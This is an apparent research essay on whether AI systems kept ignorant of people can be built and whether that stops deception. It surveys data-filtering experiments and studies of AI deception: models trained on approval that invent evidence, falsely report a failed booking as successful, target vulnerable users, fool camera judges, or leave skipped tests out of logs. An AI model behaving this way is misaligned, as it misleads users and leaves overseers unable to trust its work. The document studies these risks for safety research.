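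He also imagined an AI that is very good at mathematics but never knows whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a familiar shortcut shows it is divisible by 9. The AI would have to ignore the shortcut for this number alone. It would also need a way to avoid the answer when someone asked it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

People are hard to leave out of an AI system's training data because they affect almost everything it might learn from. For example, laboratory assistants who record temperatures from a dial tend to round to the nearest 5 and get careless late on Fridays. A system that learned to predict their table of readings accurately would learn these habits too, though it might represent them as properties of thermometers. It would then have a small implicit model of people, but an inspector searching its internals for the concept of a person might find nothing.

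A system can also acquire an implicit human model through the abilities its developers want it to have. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant noted that the best way to perform some tasks may be to reproduce an aspect of human thinking, which could carry a lot of information about human preferences. For example, a system that had learned which proofs mathematicians find elegant would know something about mathematicians.

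Still, Yudkowsky pointed out that developers would have a practical reason to exclude knowledge of people, and that a partial exclusion might be enough for that purpose. If they want to stop an AI from manipulating its operators, it does no harm for the AI to know that people round numbers. But a more capable system could infer much more from the same small facts.

### Keeping a secret from an improving system

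In 2021, Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI as a way to get honest answers from it. He worried that training might produce an AI that predicts what a person would say, because this can be easier to learn than answering honestly. An AI that knew nothing about people would have no human model to reuse. But Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, a road sign is evidence of how far drivers can see and how quickly they read. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

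Christiano's more general objection was that the plan relies on what engineers call security through obscurity. The facts that developers need to hide stay the same, while the AI gets better at working them out. A barrier that is adequate for one system might therefore fail for its successor, even if the developers maintain it perfectly. He had more hope for defences that can grow with the AI, such as adding other machine learning systems to the training process so that the process stays too complicated for the AI to predict.

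He also doubted that hiding information could prevent an AI from learning how people see the world, because training it to answer their questions already reveals this, and process feedback would reveal more.

An AI that can modify itself might also remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that has been kept from thinking about distant superintelligences that might influence it. The AI notices that it has trouble thinking about them. Its creators appear to have done this to protect it, but it can't rule out that a hostile superintelligence did, so it removes the block to be safe. The essay gives only this scenario and acknowledges that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. An AI without a model of people might notice the gap more easily, because it would keep encountering objects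 whose design it couldn't explain, such as door handles and instruction manuals.

### Testing for ignorance

Developers would need to check that an exclusion had worked. Garrabrant based this check on the test for an applicant's race in the last layer of a credit-scoring network. A comment in the discussion of Christiano's idea describes this kind of check as a game in which an adversary, usually another AI, tries to extract the forbidden information from the model's internal calculations, and developers train the model until the adversary fails.

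In credit scoring, the adversary starts without information about an applicant's race. If it predicts race much more accurately with the network's last layer than without it, that layer must contain information about race. But general facts about people are the same in every case. An adversary that correctly answers that people dislike losing money may already have contained that fact, so its answer doesn't show whether the model contains it too.

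Ideally, developers would repeat the entire training process in many worlds with different kinds of people and test whether the adversary could identify which world a model came from. Since they have only one world, they might instead start with an adversary with no knowledge of people and train it to answer questions about them using the model's calculations. The adversary might then learn the answers from its own training rather than from the model. Developers could limit its training time or computing power to prevent this, but the model could then pass even if it stored the knowledge in a form the weaker adversary can't read.

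A narrower test could still work for facts that differ from person to person. For instance, developers could check whether a system's calculations reveal which of two operators wrote today's instructions. But a system that passed might know a great deal about how operators in general react.

Asking the system questions is simpler, but a system can answer correctly without having the knowledge being tested. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge related to biological threats with four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper therefore also used a version that left out questions other language models could answer from the options alone. A clean test of ignorance about people would probably be harder to write, because the wording of a question often shows what its author considers a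 sensible answer.

### What competence requires an agent to learn

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it is good at achieving its goals. They described its environment as a set of states, and let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal of depth n has up to n subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, it is at least 80% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any goal up to depth n.

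Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see how such an agent acts when given different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The agent's behaviour therefore contains a model of its environment, however its developers designed or trained it.

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a delivery robot knocks on doors, and P is the probability that someone answers. We offer the robot a choice of two goals: knock 50 times and get at most k answers, or knock 50 times and get more than k. Its first move must show which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the more likely goal, so if we repeat the offer for every value of k, its choice will change near the number of answers that 50 knocks typically produce. If the change comes at about 15, P is about 0.3. We learn this without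 looking inside the robot or asking it for a probability.

Fifty knocks make a goal of depth 101, because each knock involves two subgoals (to knock and to get the required result) and the first move adds another. If the robot is perfect, so that δ = 0, and P is 0.5, the error is at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

Even if the robot were only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible one, the error would be at most 0.1.

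Suppose that one knock in 1,000 startles somebody into falling down the stairs. With P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, over four times P, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the theorem. This is because the robot should bet on no falls in 50 knocks whether the probability of a fall is 0.001 or zero, and that remains the better bet until the probability reaches about 1.4%. Goals would need a depth of about 2,000 to bring the bound down to P, and about 200,000 to bring it down to a tenth of P. The robot might learn about the falls in some other way, but it doesn't need to know about them to be competent at shorter goals.

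To do long tasks well among people, a system has to learn how they usually respond, which might include what makes an operator approve a report. It could still fail to learn that one of its routine actions occasionally injures someone. This is a problem for anyone who wants a system to understand injuries but not minds.

But the theorem doesn't apply directly to real people. It assumes a finite number of states, probabilities that never change, and an agent that observes everything relevant. People change how they respond to a machine, and nobody can observe their thoughts. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible harms such as death.

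The condition on competence seems to matter less. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent violated the condition by failing completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

A defender of blind systems can accept all of this, provided the system's tasks don't involve people. An agent that is very good at symbolic proofs has to encode the world of symbols it works in, but that world contains no people. Even when the tasks do involve people, the theorem shows only that the agent must encode the probabilities of what happens next, not that it represents anyone's beliefs or uses its model for planning.

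Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. To choose between two doorbells, for example, it needs to know only which is more likely to bring someone to the door, not how likely either is to do so. The theorem's conclusion may therefore not apply to the myopic systems that Hubinger and *MONA* describe. But these systems can still learn about people from their data, as language models do.

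*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment. The guarantee is weaker for these agents. For a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the bound rises from 0.07 to about 0.11 when P is 0.5, and from 0.0045 to about 0.035 when P is 0.001. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would do at least half as well as the best agent without revealing anything. For agents that don't randomise, the paper shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

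Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the states themselves, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know about the hidden states. This distinction matters for people because their beliefs are hidden. A system whose goal is to get an operator to click "approve" has to predict the click, but the theorem doesn't show that it has to model the belief behind it.

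### What filtering has removed

Filtering experiments show more directly how much knowledge developers can keep out of a language model, but they all targeted much narrower subjects than people in general.

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers drew up a blocklist of terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept almost half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models scored at about chance on threat-related questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers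 found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

An Anthropic team got a smaller effect when it filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge and skills.

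Chen and colleagues also had trouble predicting which filter would work. In a preliminary test, a large language model following written instructions was the best classifier at recognising harmful documents. But when they added it as a second filtering stage, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspected that the AI-written documents in the preliminary test were too different from real training data.

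*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving their knowledge of biology, by filtering their training data. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When the filter removed individual tokens, this model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with a result equivalent to cutting the computing power to about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little knowledge of biology but showed no noticeable loss on tests of subjects further from medicine. Filtering was more effective on larger models.

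Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered most discussion of AI out of a model's training data, including science fiction villains such as HAL 9000. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the data in the main stage of training. They then gave this model and an unfiltered one scenarios in which an AI assistant could either behave acceptably or misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The unfiltered model chose to misbehave 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on general tests and the unfiltered one 49%.

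But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, the model chose the bad action only 9% of the time, even without a filter. The added documents lowered scores on the general tests by up to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues noted that many of these documents show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, something the filtered model had rarely or never seen.

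The scenarios measured what the models chose rather than what they knew. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this distinction may explain why filtering succeeds for some targets and not others. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as using abusive language doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and filtering has been less reliable against it.

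### Whether the knowledge comes back

Filtering would be of little use if extra training could quickly restore the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over 10,000 training steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge.

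The researchers acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who could run it could probably run it for longer. They thought the main obstacle would be finding enough expert text, since the collection they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would disappear if the missing knowledge were about people, because text about them is free and almost unlimited.

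Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models much worse at answering from the abstracts. But nothing the team tried held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts. A blind system could similarly learn about people from its work, for example by reading its operators' emails.

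Chen and colleagues left both kinds of test to future work. The token-level filtering study did test fine-tuning. It found that restoring medical ability took about 13 times as much text after filtering as after a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model. For larger models, however, restoring the ability took a smaller share of the computing power used to train them.

The filtered models could also distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered ones. This helps if developers want a model to refuse medical questions. But it also means a model may be able to recognise the subject it knows nothing about, which is the first step in the scenario where an AI removes its own exclusion.

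### Training data from other AI systems

Developers might try to avoid human text by having an existing language model generate, say, a million physics exercises. The exercises need not mention people, but they might still pass on traits of the model that wrote them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it sometimes became much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same trained network.

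The effect is fragile even then. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about a favourite animal before training. After training, this rose to 50.4% with the opening instructions used in training, but only to 12.9% without them.

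This is weak evidence that knowledge of people would leak into a blind system. The numbers passed on a preference, not an understanding of cats or cat lovers, and the student already knew what a cat was. A student that shared a base model with an ordinary language model wouldn't be blind to begin with. The experiments do show that inspecting the data isn't enough, since Nief and colleagues had removed everything except three-digit numbers and separators. Developers who wanted to use AI-generated exercises would therefore be safer training the blind system from scratch. Even then, the exercises could carry information through the teacher's choice of problems and wording.

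### Why people are a harder target than medicine

The existing results probably make filtering out knowledge of people look easier than it would be. Text about biological threats is easier to filter because it is rare and mostly uses a distinctive vocabulary. But people appear in recipes, legal contracts and the acknowledgements of physics papers. Even a page that never mentions anyone shows what its author thought readers would find confusing.

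Models can also learn from what a filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. If 40% of a training set of 500 billion tokens contained information about people, a filter that caught 99% of it would still miss 2 billion tokens, more than six times as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* team used to attack its models. The token-level study found that even a small increase in a classifier's errors makes filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more of what they want to keep. The damage was small when the study filtered out medicine, which borders mainly on biology, but an aggressive filter for people might remove most of the text.

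The researchers found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but warned that the trend could reverse for much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed. The largest models in any of these experiments had only about 7 billion parameters. Developers who want a system that knows almost nothing about people would probably do better to start with simulations or self-play than to try to remove information about people from human text.

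## Whether a system without a model of people stops deceiving and manipulating

A system trained only on simulations or self-play might know almost nothing about people and still mislead them. It could do so in two ways, and ignorance of people protects against one much better than the other.

### Two routes to deception

A system plans a deception when it predicts how someone will react to possible messages and picks the one that will leave them with a false belief that suits its goal. Deception can also arise by selection, when training rewards outputs that happen to fool a judge. The system then produces more of those outputs, even if nothing inside it represents the judge. Similarly, a moth that looks like bark deceives birds without knowing they exist. Its species came to look that way because birds ate the moths that were easier to see.

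*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive to manipulate people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it reasons or plans about how manipulation serves an objective. Withholding knowledge of people makes planning harder but does not remove the incentive.

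Some people would say that deception has to be planned. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require intention. It roughly counts a signal as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief that she then acts on in a way that benefits the system. But it also lists planning among the abilities that deception requires, which fits a swindler better than a moth. Someone who relies on a faulty bridge design suffers the same harm whether or not the system planned to deceive her.

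A simple model of training shows why ignorance is weak protection against selection. Assume that each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to the approval it earns. If judges approve misleading attempts with probability m and honest attempts with probability h, then after t rounds

odds of misleading = initial odds × (m / h)ᵗ.

Honest work is often harder, so it can earn less approval than a good imitation. If m is 0.6 and h is 0.4, a trick that starts out as 1% of attempts becomes the more common behaviour by round 12 and makes up 97% of attempts by round 20. The formula does not include what the system knows. Knowledge of people mainly affects the starting share, because a system that knows what judges overlook will try more tricks. But cutting that share from 1% to 0.01% only delays the point at which the trick becomes more common from round 12 to round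 23, and ignorance prevents this only if the system never tries the trick.

### Theory of mind and the ability to deceive

Planned deception depends on theory of mind almost by definition. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, an agent that intends to create a false belief must treat that belief as a step in its own plan. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) applies this idea in an experiment where agents compete for a reward box. The researchers designed one kind of agent to ignore how others will interpret its behaviour, so it goes straight to the box and can't deceive. The other kind represents its rival's beliefs and gives misleading signals.

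In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people between rooms, without persuading them in conversation. To create a false belief, for example, a model might send a character out of the kitchen before moving the coffee machine. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. The much older Claude 3 Haiku achieved only one of 440 false-belief goals, although it correctly answered every question about 44 of the matching stories.

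All six models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about six times higher with true beliefs. Slater and colleagues considered this a good sign for safety, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. The tasks also specified which beliefs to create, so the results measure ability and not inclination.

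A poker experiment comes closer to testing what happens when a system lacks a model of its victims. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, ran 20 sessions in which three copies of Claude played 100 hands against one another. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands, and they soon wrote down how their opponents tended to play. One noted that an opponent folded under pressure late in a hand, then raised three times with weak cards until the opponent folded. Agents without notes developed no models of their opponents.

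Lin and Hou counted two kinds of deception. Bluffs based on a prediction about a particular opponent occurred in 18.2% of hands when the agents had both notes and advice on poker strategy, in 11.6% when they had only notes, and never when they had no notes. Simple bluffs, in which an agent raised with a weak hand regardless of its opponent, still occurred in 14.0% to 19.8% of hands.

The zero is weak evidence, because an agent that couldn't write notes had little chance to show that it was modelling anyone. The agents that could write notes labelled their opponents in the right direction only 55.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Even the agents without notes had learned about people from human text.

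The simple bluffs are more worrying for defenders of blind systems. A player who raises only with strong cards shows that her hand is strong whenever she raises, so a good strategy includes some bluffing, whoever the opponent is. Pluribus, a program that beat professional players in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. It belongs near 0 on Shah's scale of human information, yet it deceived people. But it had to reason about opponents, which supports Garrabrant's concern that a ban on modelling people might have to cover agents in general.

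Older language models were much weaker at this kind of reasoning. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, proposed testing theory of mind as a warning sign of deception. They compared several open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI and found that the models' reading comprehension had improved, but their theory of mind had not improved as much. They concluded that none of these models could yet scheme against its overseers.

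*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models on both understanding false beliefs and deceiving. In some tasks, the models had to predict where a misinformed person would look for a valuable object, and in others they had to choose which room to point out to a burglar who wanted to steal it. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer in at least 98% of the simpler burglar tasks, while early models performed at about chance. Across the ten models, understanding false beliefs correlated with the ability to deceive at 0.61 for one type of task and 0.67 for another. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and differences in general ability between the models would produce the same correlation.

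*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that Hagendorff's prompts supplied both what the other person knew and a goal that required deceiving them. The tasks therefore can't show that a model would form a deceptive goal on its own. This limitation matters less to the case for withholding models of people, which is about removing the ability to deceive.

### What training on approval teaches

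In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards based on human judgements. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, but barely improved accuracy. With the reward designed for this task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to invent evidence, pick out convenient passages and make consistent but false arguments.

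Their programming experiment is closer to pure selection. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward on, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest unit tests (short automatic checks). This roughly imitated how their evaluators, ten students with ten minutes per program, checked programs. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and could pass the evaluators' own tests while being wrong. Training on two unit tests, which contain very little information about people, still produced programs that fooled people.

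Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad behaviour in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs on cue, but here it did no better than chance. The detector may have been unsuited to the job. But if selection leaves no trace of the judge inside a system, Garrabrant's proposed tool for detecting thoughts about people would miss the deception too.

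*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on thumbs up or down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure earned bad feedback, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

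Withholding a model of people would probably stop the targeting but not the lying, because the two require different knowledge. To lie about a booking, the model only needs to have learned that one kind of message gets more approval than another. To target the 2%, it also has to recognise them, which it did from background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A system that couldn't interpret these cues would have to treat all users alike, and if it encouraged everyone, it would lose the approval of the other 98%.

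Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users would reward harmful advice or political flattery, and the researchers measured how much worse a model treated them than the other users. In the therapy setting, where the prompt described the user's vulnerability, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (rank correlation with size −0.84). In the other two settings, a model had to infer the vulnerability from how the user wrote, and larger models exploited it more (0.81 and 0.72).

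Further experiments traced the reversal partly to these hidden cues and partly to other differences, such as whether the model played a therapist. We would expect roughly this if understanding people better makes it easier to exploit them selectively. But other language models played the users and scored their satisfaction, so nobody knows how large the effect would be with real people.

### Fooling a judge without knowing there is one

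A clear case of deception by selection occurred in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched short videos of its attempts, and their judgements determined the reward. As Hagendorff recounts, the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

The hand's controller could learn this without representing a viewer. Some of its movements happened to block the camera's view in a way that misled the judges, the judges preferred them, and training made them more common. Training did use a separate network to predict the judges' preferences, but people could have scored every attempt themselves with the same result. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth. In the formula above, this lowers m, the approval that misleading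 attempts earn, without changing the system's knowledge.

The same pressure can act on what a system reports about its own work. Suppose developers want to discourage a blind chemistry system from skipping tests, but mistakenly penalise it only when its log mentions a skipped test. The system can avoid the penalty by leaving skipped tests out of the log while skipping as many as before. Training would favour this whether or not the system had a model of anyone who might read the log.

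### Persuasion without knowing the person

Even deliberate persuasion may depend less on knowing the individual than one might expect. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. Training and prompting the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness much more than tailoring their messages to each person did. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the models to include more information, and they also made the models less accurate.

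*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a controlled game. A persuader had to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The listener was missing four of the nine relevant facts. Two of these would win her over, but if she learned all four she would choose a proposal the persuader didn't want. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others had to find out. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

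| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | o3, listener's mind shown | People, hidden | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with her own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to work out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. It did far better with people, although it asked them only one question every two games or so. Mostly it revealed facts, four or five per game, while human persuaders revealed about two. People were also more forthcoming than the bot, which never volunteered anything.

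When people used their own values, o3 appeared to succeed twice as often if it was shown what the listener knew and wanted. But the two success rates come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant under looser rules about which games to include. Not all of this persuasion was harmful. In the role-playing games, people never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same facts, and in 19% of cases they made a better one.

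Withholding information about individuals would therefore leave a language model quite persuasive. A system without a model of people would know less than o3 did, because o3 had learned from human text how people argue and what they tend to find convincing. Nobody has measured how persuasive a system would be without that general knowledge. Such a system could still give its reviewers an overwhelming number of favourable facts about its own design, and if reviewers tended to approve longer reports, selecting for approval would make its reports longer.

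### False beliefs by accident

A system without a model of people is also more likely to change what they know or believe without aiming to. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) describes how this can happen. For example, if someone moves the dishes to another cupboard and says nothing, the rest of the household is left with a false belief about where the dishes are.

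To prevent such harm, they gave a robot an additional reward at the end of its task, proportional to

E[V(h, s)].

Here s is the true state of the world, h is what a person has observed, and V is how well things will go for her from then on. The robot averages over what she might want. The formula needs both h and s because she chooses her next action based on what she has observed, but what happens to her depends on the true state.

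In one of their experiments, a robot cooks a meal in a simulated kitchen with a wet floor. The person who uses the kitchen next can't see the water, but she can see a warning sign. The robot's quickest route knocks the sign over. A robot rewarded only for cooking took that route, and she slipped and lost 10 points. A second robot also considered her welfare but assumed that she could see everything. It knocked the sign over too, because it expected her to notice the water. Only the robot that allowed for what she couldn't see went around the sign, and it lost 2 points by doing so.

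The second robot had some model of the person and a reason to protect her, and lacked only a model of what she didn't know. This is a problem for plans that give a system information about human bodies but not minds, since such a system could predict exactly how a fall would injure someone and still remove the warning.

The method is limited because Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human behaviours by hand, and because the robot avoids causing a false belief only if the belief would make things go worse for the person later. Knowing more can also harm the person. In another experiment, the robot left a cupboard open, and the person found expired food there, ate it and became ill.

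A general penalty on side effects might have protected the sign without any model of people, but it would do less to prevent misleading statements. If a blind system truthfully reports "no failures observed" because it ran no tests, its reader may conclude that the design passed. To predict this mistake, the system would need to know what readers usually assume.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception by how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than four earlier ones did, and training on it significantly reduced deception. But calculating it requires an estimate of the listener's beliefs. Even if developers had a separate system make that estimate, training a blind system on the results would gradually teach it about listeners.

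### Which deceptions would remain

The table below gives the likely effect of withholding models of people on different kinds of deception. Nobody has tested a capable system without such models, so these are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of deception | What makes it possible | Likely effect of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring a lie to one person, or targeting people who are easy to fool | A model of individuals | Large reduction |
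| Behaving well until overseers can no longer intervene | A model of the overseers | Large reduction while the system stays ignorant |
| Bluffing an opponent | Reasoning about agents, or self-play against them | Little change |
| Producing work that looks better than it is | A reward for approval, or for an incomplete check | Slower to develop, but still likely |
| Leaving failures out of reports | A penalty for reporting them | Little change |
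| Misleading someone by accident | Ignorance of what she will assume | Increase |

Withholding models of people gives much better protection against deception and manipulation if human approval plays no part in training. Kumar and Garrabrant expected reviewers to exert only weak selection pressure on a system, because engineers would audit and repair it only a few times. Reinforcement learning from human approval can apply the same pressure thousands of times. It may also lead the system to develop the model of people that was withheld, because a system that has to win approval on many different tasks gains by learning to predict its judges, and can then use those predictions to plan.

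Developers could avoid this by replacing the judges with automatic checks, as they do for mathematical proofs, but people who trusted a check would accept any errors it missed. Proof checkers miss very few errors, but Wen and colleagues' two unit tests missed enough that their evaluators were wrong almost half the time.

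## Which tasks tolerate blindness to people and which become dangerous

An automatic check is only as good as the description of success behind it, and people can write a complete description for some tasks but not for others. Whether a blind system is safe to use therefore depends heavily on the task, and also on what happens to the system's output before it reaches anyone.

### Five questions to ask of a task

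Suppose a blind system produces N designs, and a fraction d of them carry a danger to people that the system can't see. A reviewer catches a fraction c of the dangerous ones. Each one she misses does an average amount of damage L before somebody notices and stops it. The expected damage is then

N × d × (1 − c) × L.

The fraction d is small when the goal includes everything that matters to people, so we should ask whether anyone can state and check success without mentioning people. A hospital manager can't, but a chip designer can, because speed, heat and area cover nearly everything she wants.

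The catch rate c depends on whether an informed person reviews the output before it takes effect. If 20 of 1,000 designs carry a hidden danger, a reviewer who catches 95% of them lets 1 through, and a reviewer who catches half lets 10 through. For the weaker reviewer to let only 1 through, the system would have to produce 2 dangerous designs instead of 20. A blind system therefore moves much of the responsibility for safety to the reviewer, who gets no warnings from the system about what to look for.

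A system that models people wouldn't necessarily be safer. It might produce only 5 dangerous designs in 1,000. But if it had also learned what the reviewer likes, and she caught half of those designs instead of 95%, two or three would get through, which is more than with the blind system and the good reviewer.

We should also ask whether people will react to the system's output, because their reactions can defeat the goal and invalidate the review. A beam carries the same load whether or not anyone has read the plans. But a wider road attracts drivers who weren't there when the engineers counted cars, so the design can fail even after an honest review.

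The damage depends on whether anyone can undo the effects. A bad bus timetable makes passengers wait longer for a few weeks, but a harmful food additive may have made thousands of people ill before a doctor connects it with their symptoms.

The formula covers only accidents. Whether the person who requested the output could misuse it is a separate question, because review does not help if the reviewer wants a dangerous output.

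The table applies these questions to ten tasks. The answers are judgements, and they would change if people used the system differently.

| Task | Can anyone state and check success without mentioning people? | Does an informed person review it first? | Do people react to it? | Can anyone undo the effects? | Could the requester misuse it? | Blindness is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Hardly | Yes | Rarely, for example to break codes | Tolerable |
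| Software verification | Yes, given a good specification | Yes | Hardly | Usually, with a patch | Sometimes, to find flaws to attack | Tolerable |
| Protein structure | Yes, by experiment | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes, to help design toxins | Tolerable |
| Chip layout | Yes | Yes, in simulation and testing | Hardly | Not after manufacture, except by recall | Rarely | Tolerable |
| Drug and materials design | Only in part | Yes for drugs, less so for materials | A little | Not for people already harmed | Yes | Borderline |
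| Laboratory automation | Only in part | The plan, but rarely each movement | Yes, if staff are nearby | Often not | Yes | Borderline |
| Transit or power-grid design | Only in part | Yes, often for years | Yes | Slowly and at great cost | Yes, to find weak points | Borderline |
| Robots among people | No | No | Constantly | Not injuries | Yes | Dangerous |
| Medical triage | No | Sometimes, in a hurry | Yes | Often not | Yes, to deny care | Dangerous |
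| Content recommendation | No | No | Yes | Only in part | Yes, for propaganda | Dangerous |

The factors in the formula multiply, so one very favorable factor can offset an unfavorable one. Nobody can change a chip after manufacture, but engineers test the layout so thoroughly beforehand that this rarely matters. A robot in a busy corridor has no comparable safeguard, as the two road accidents showed.

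Drugs and materials share a row, but people are better protected from harmful drugs because regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, while a material such as a sofa coating gets no clinical trial. The mass transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant used to argue for blindness is also a borderline case. Planners can study a proposed railway for years, but people choose homes and jobs to suit it once it opens, when it is too late to move the tunnels.

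### Proving theorems

Theorem proving is the clearest case of a task that a system blind to people could do safely. *Thoughts on Human Models* cites it as a complex, well-specified task that is independent of people. A proof checker can verify the proofs.

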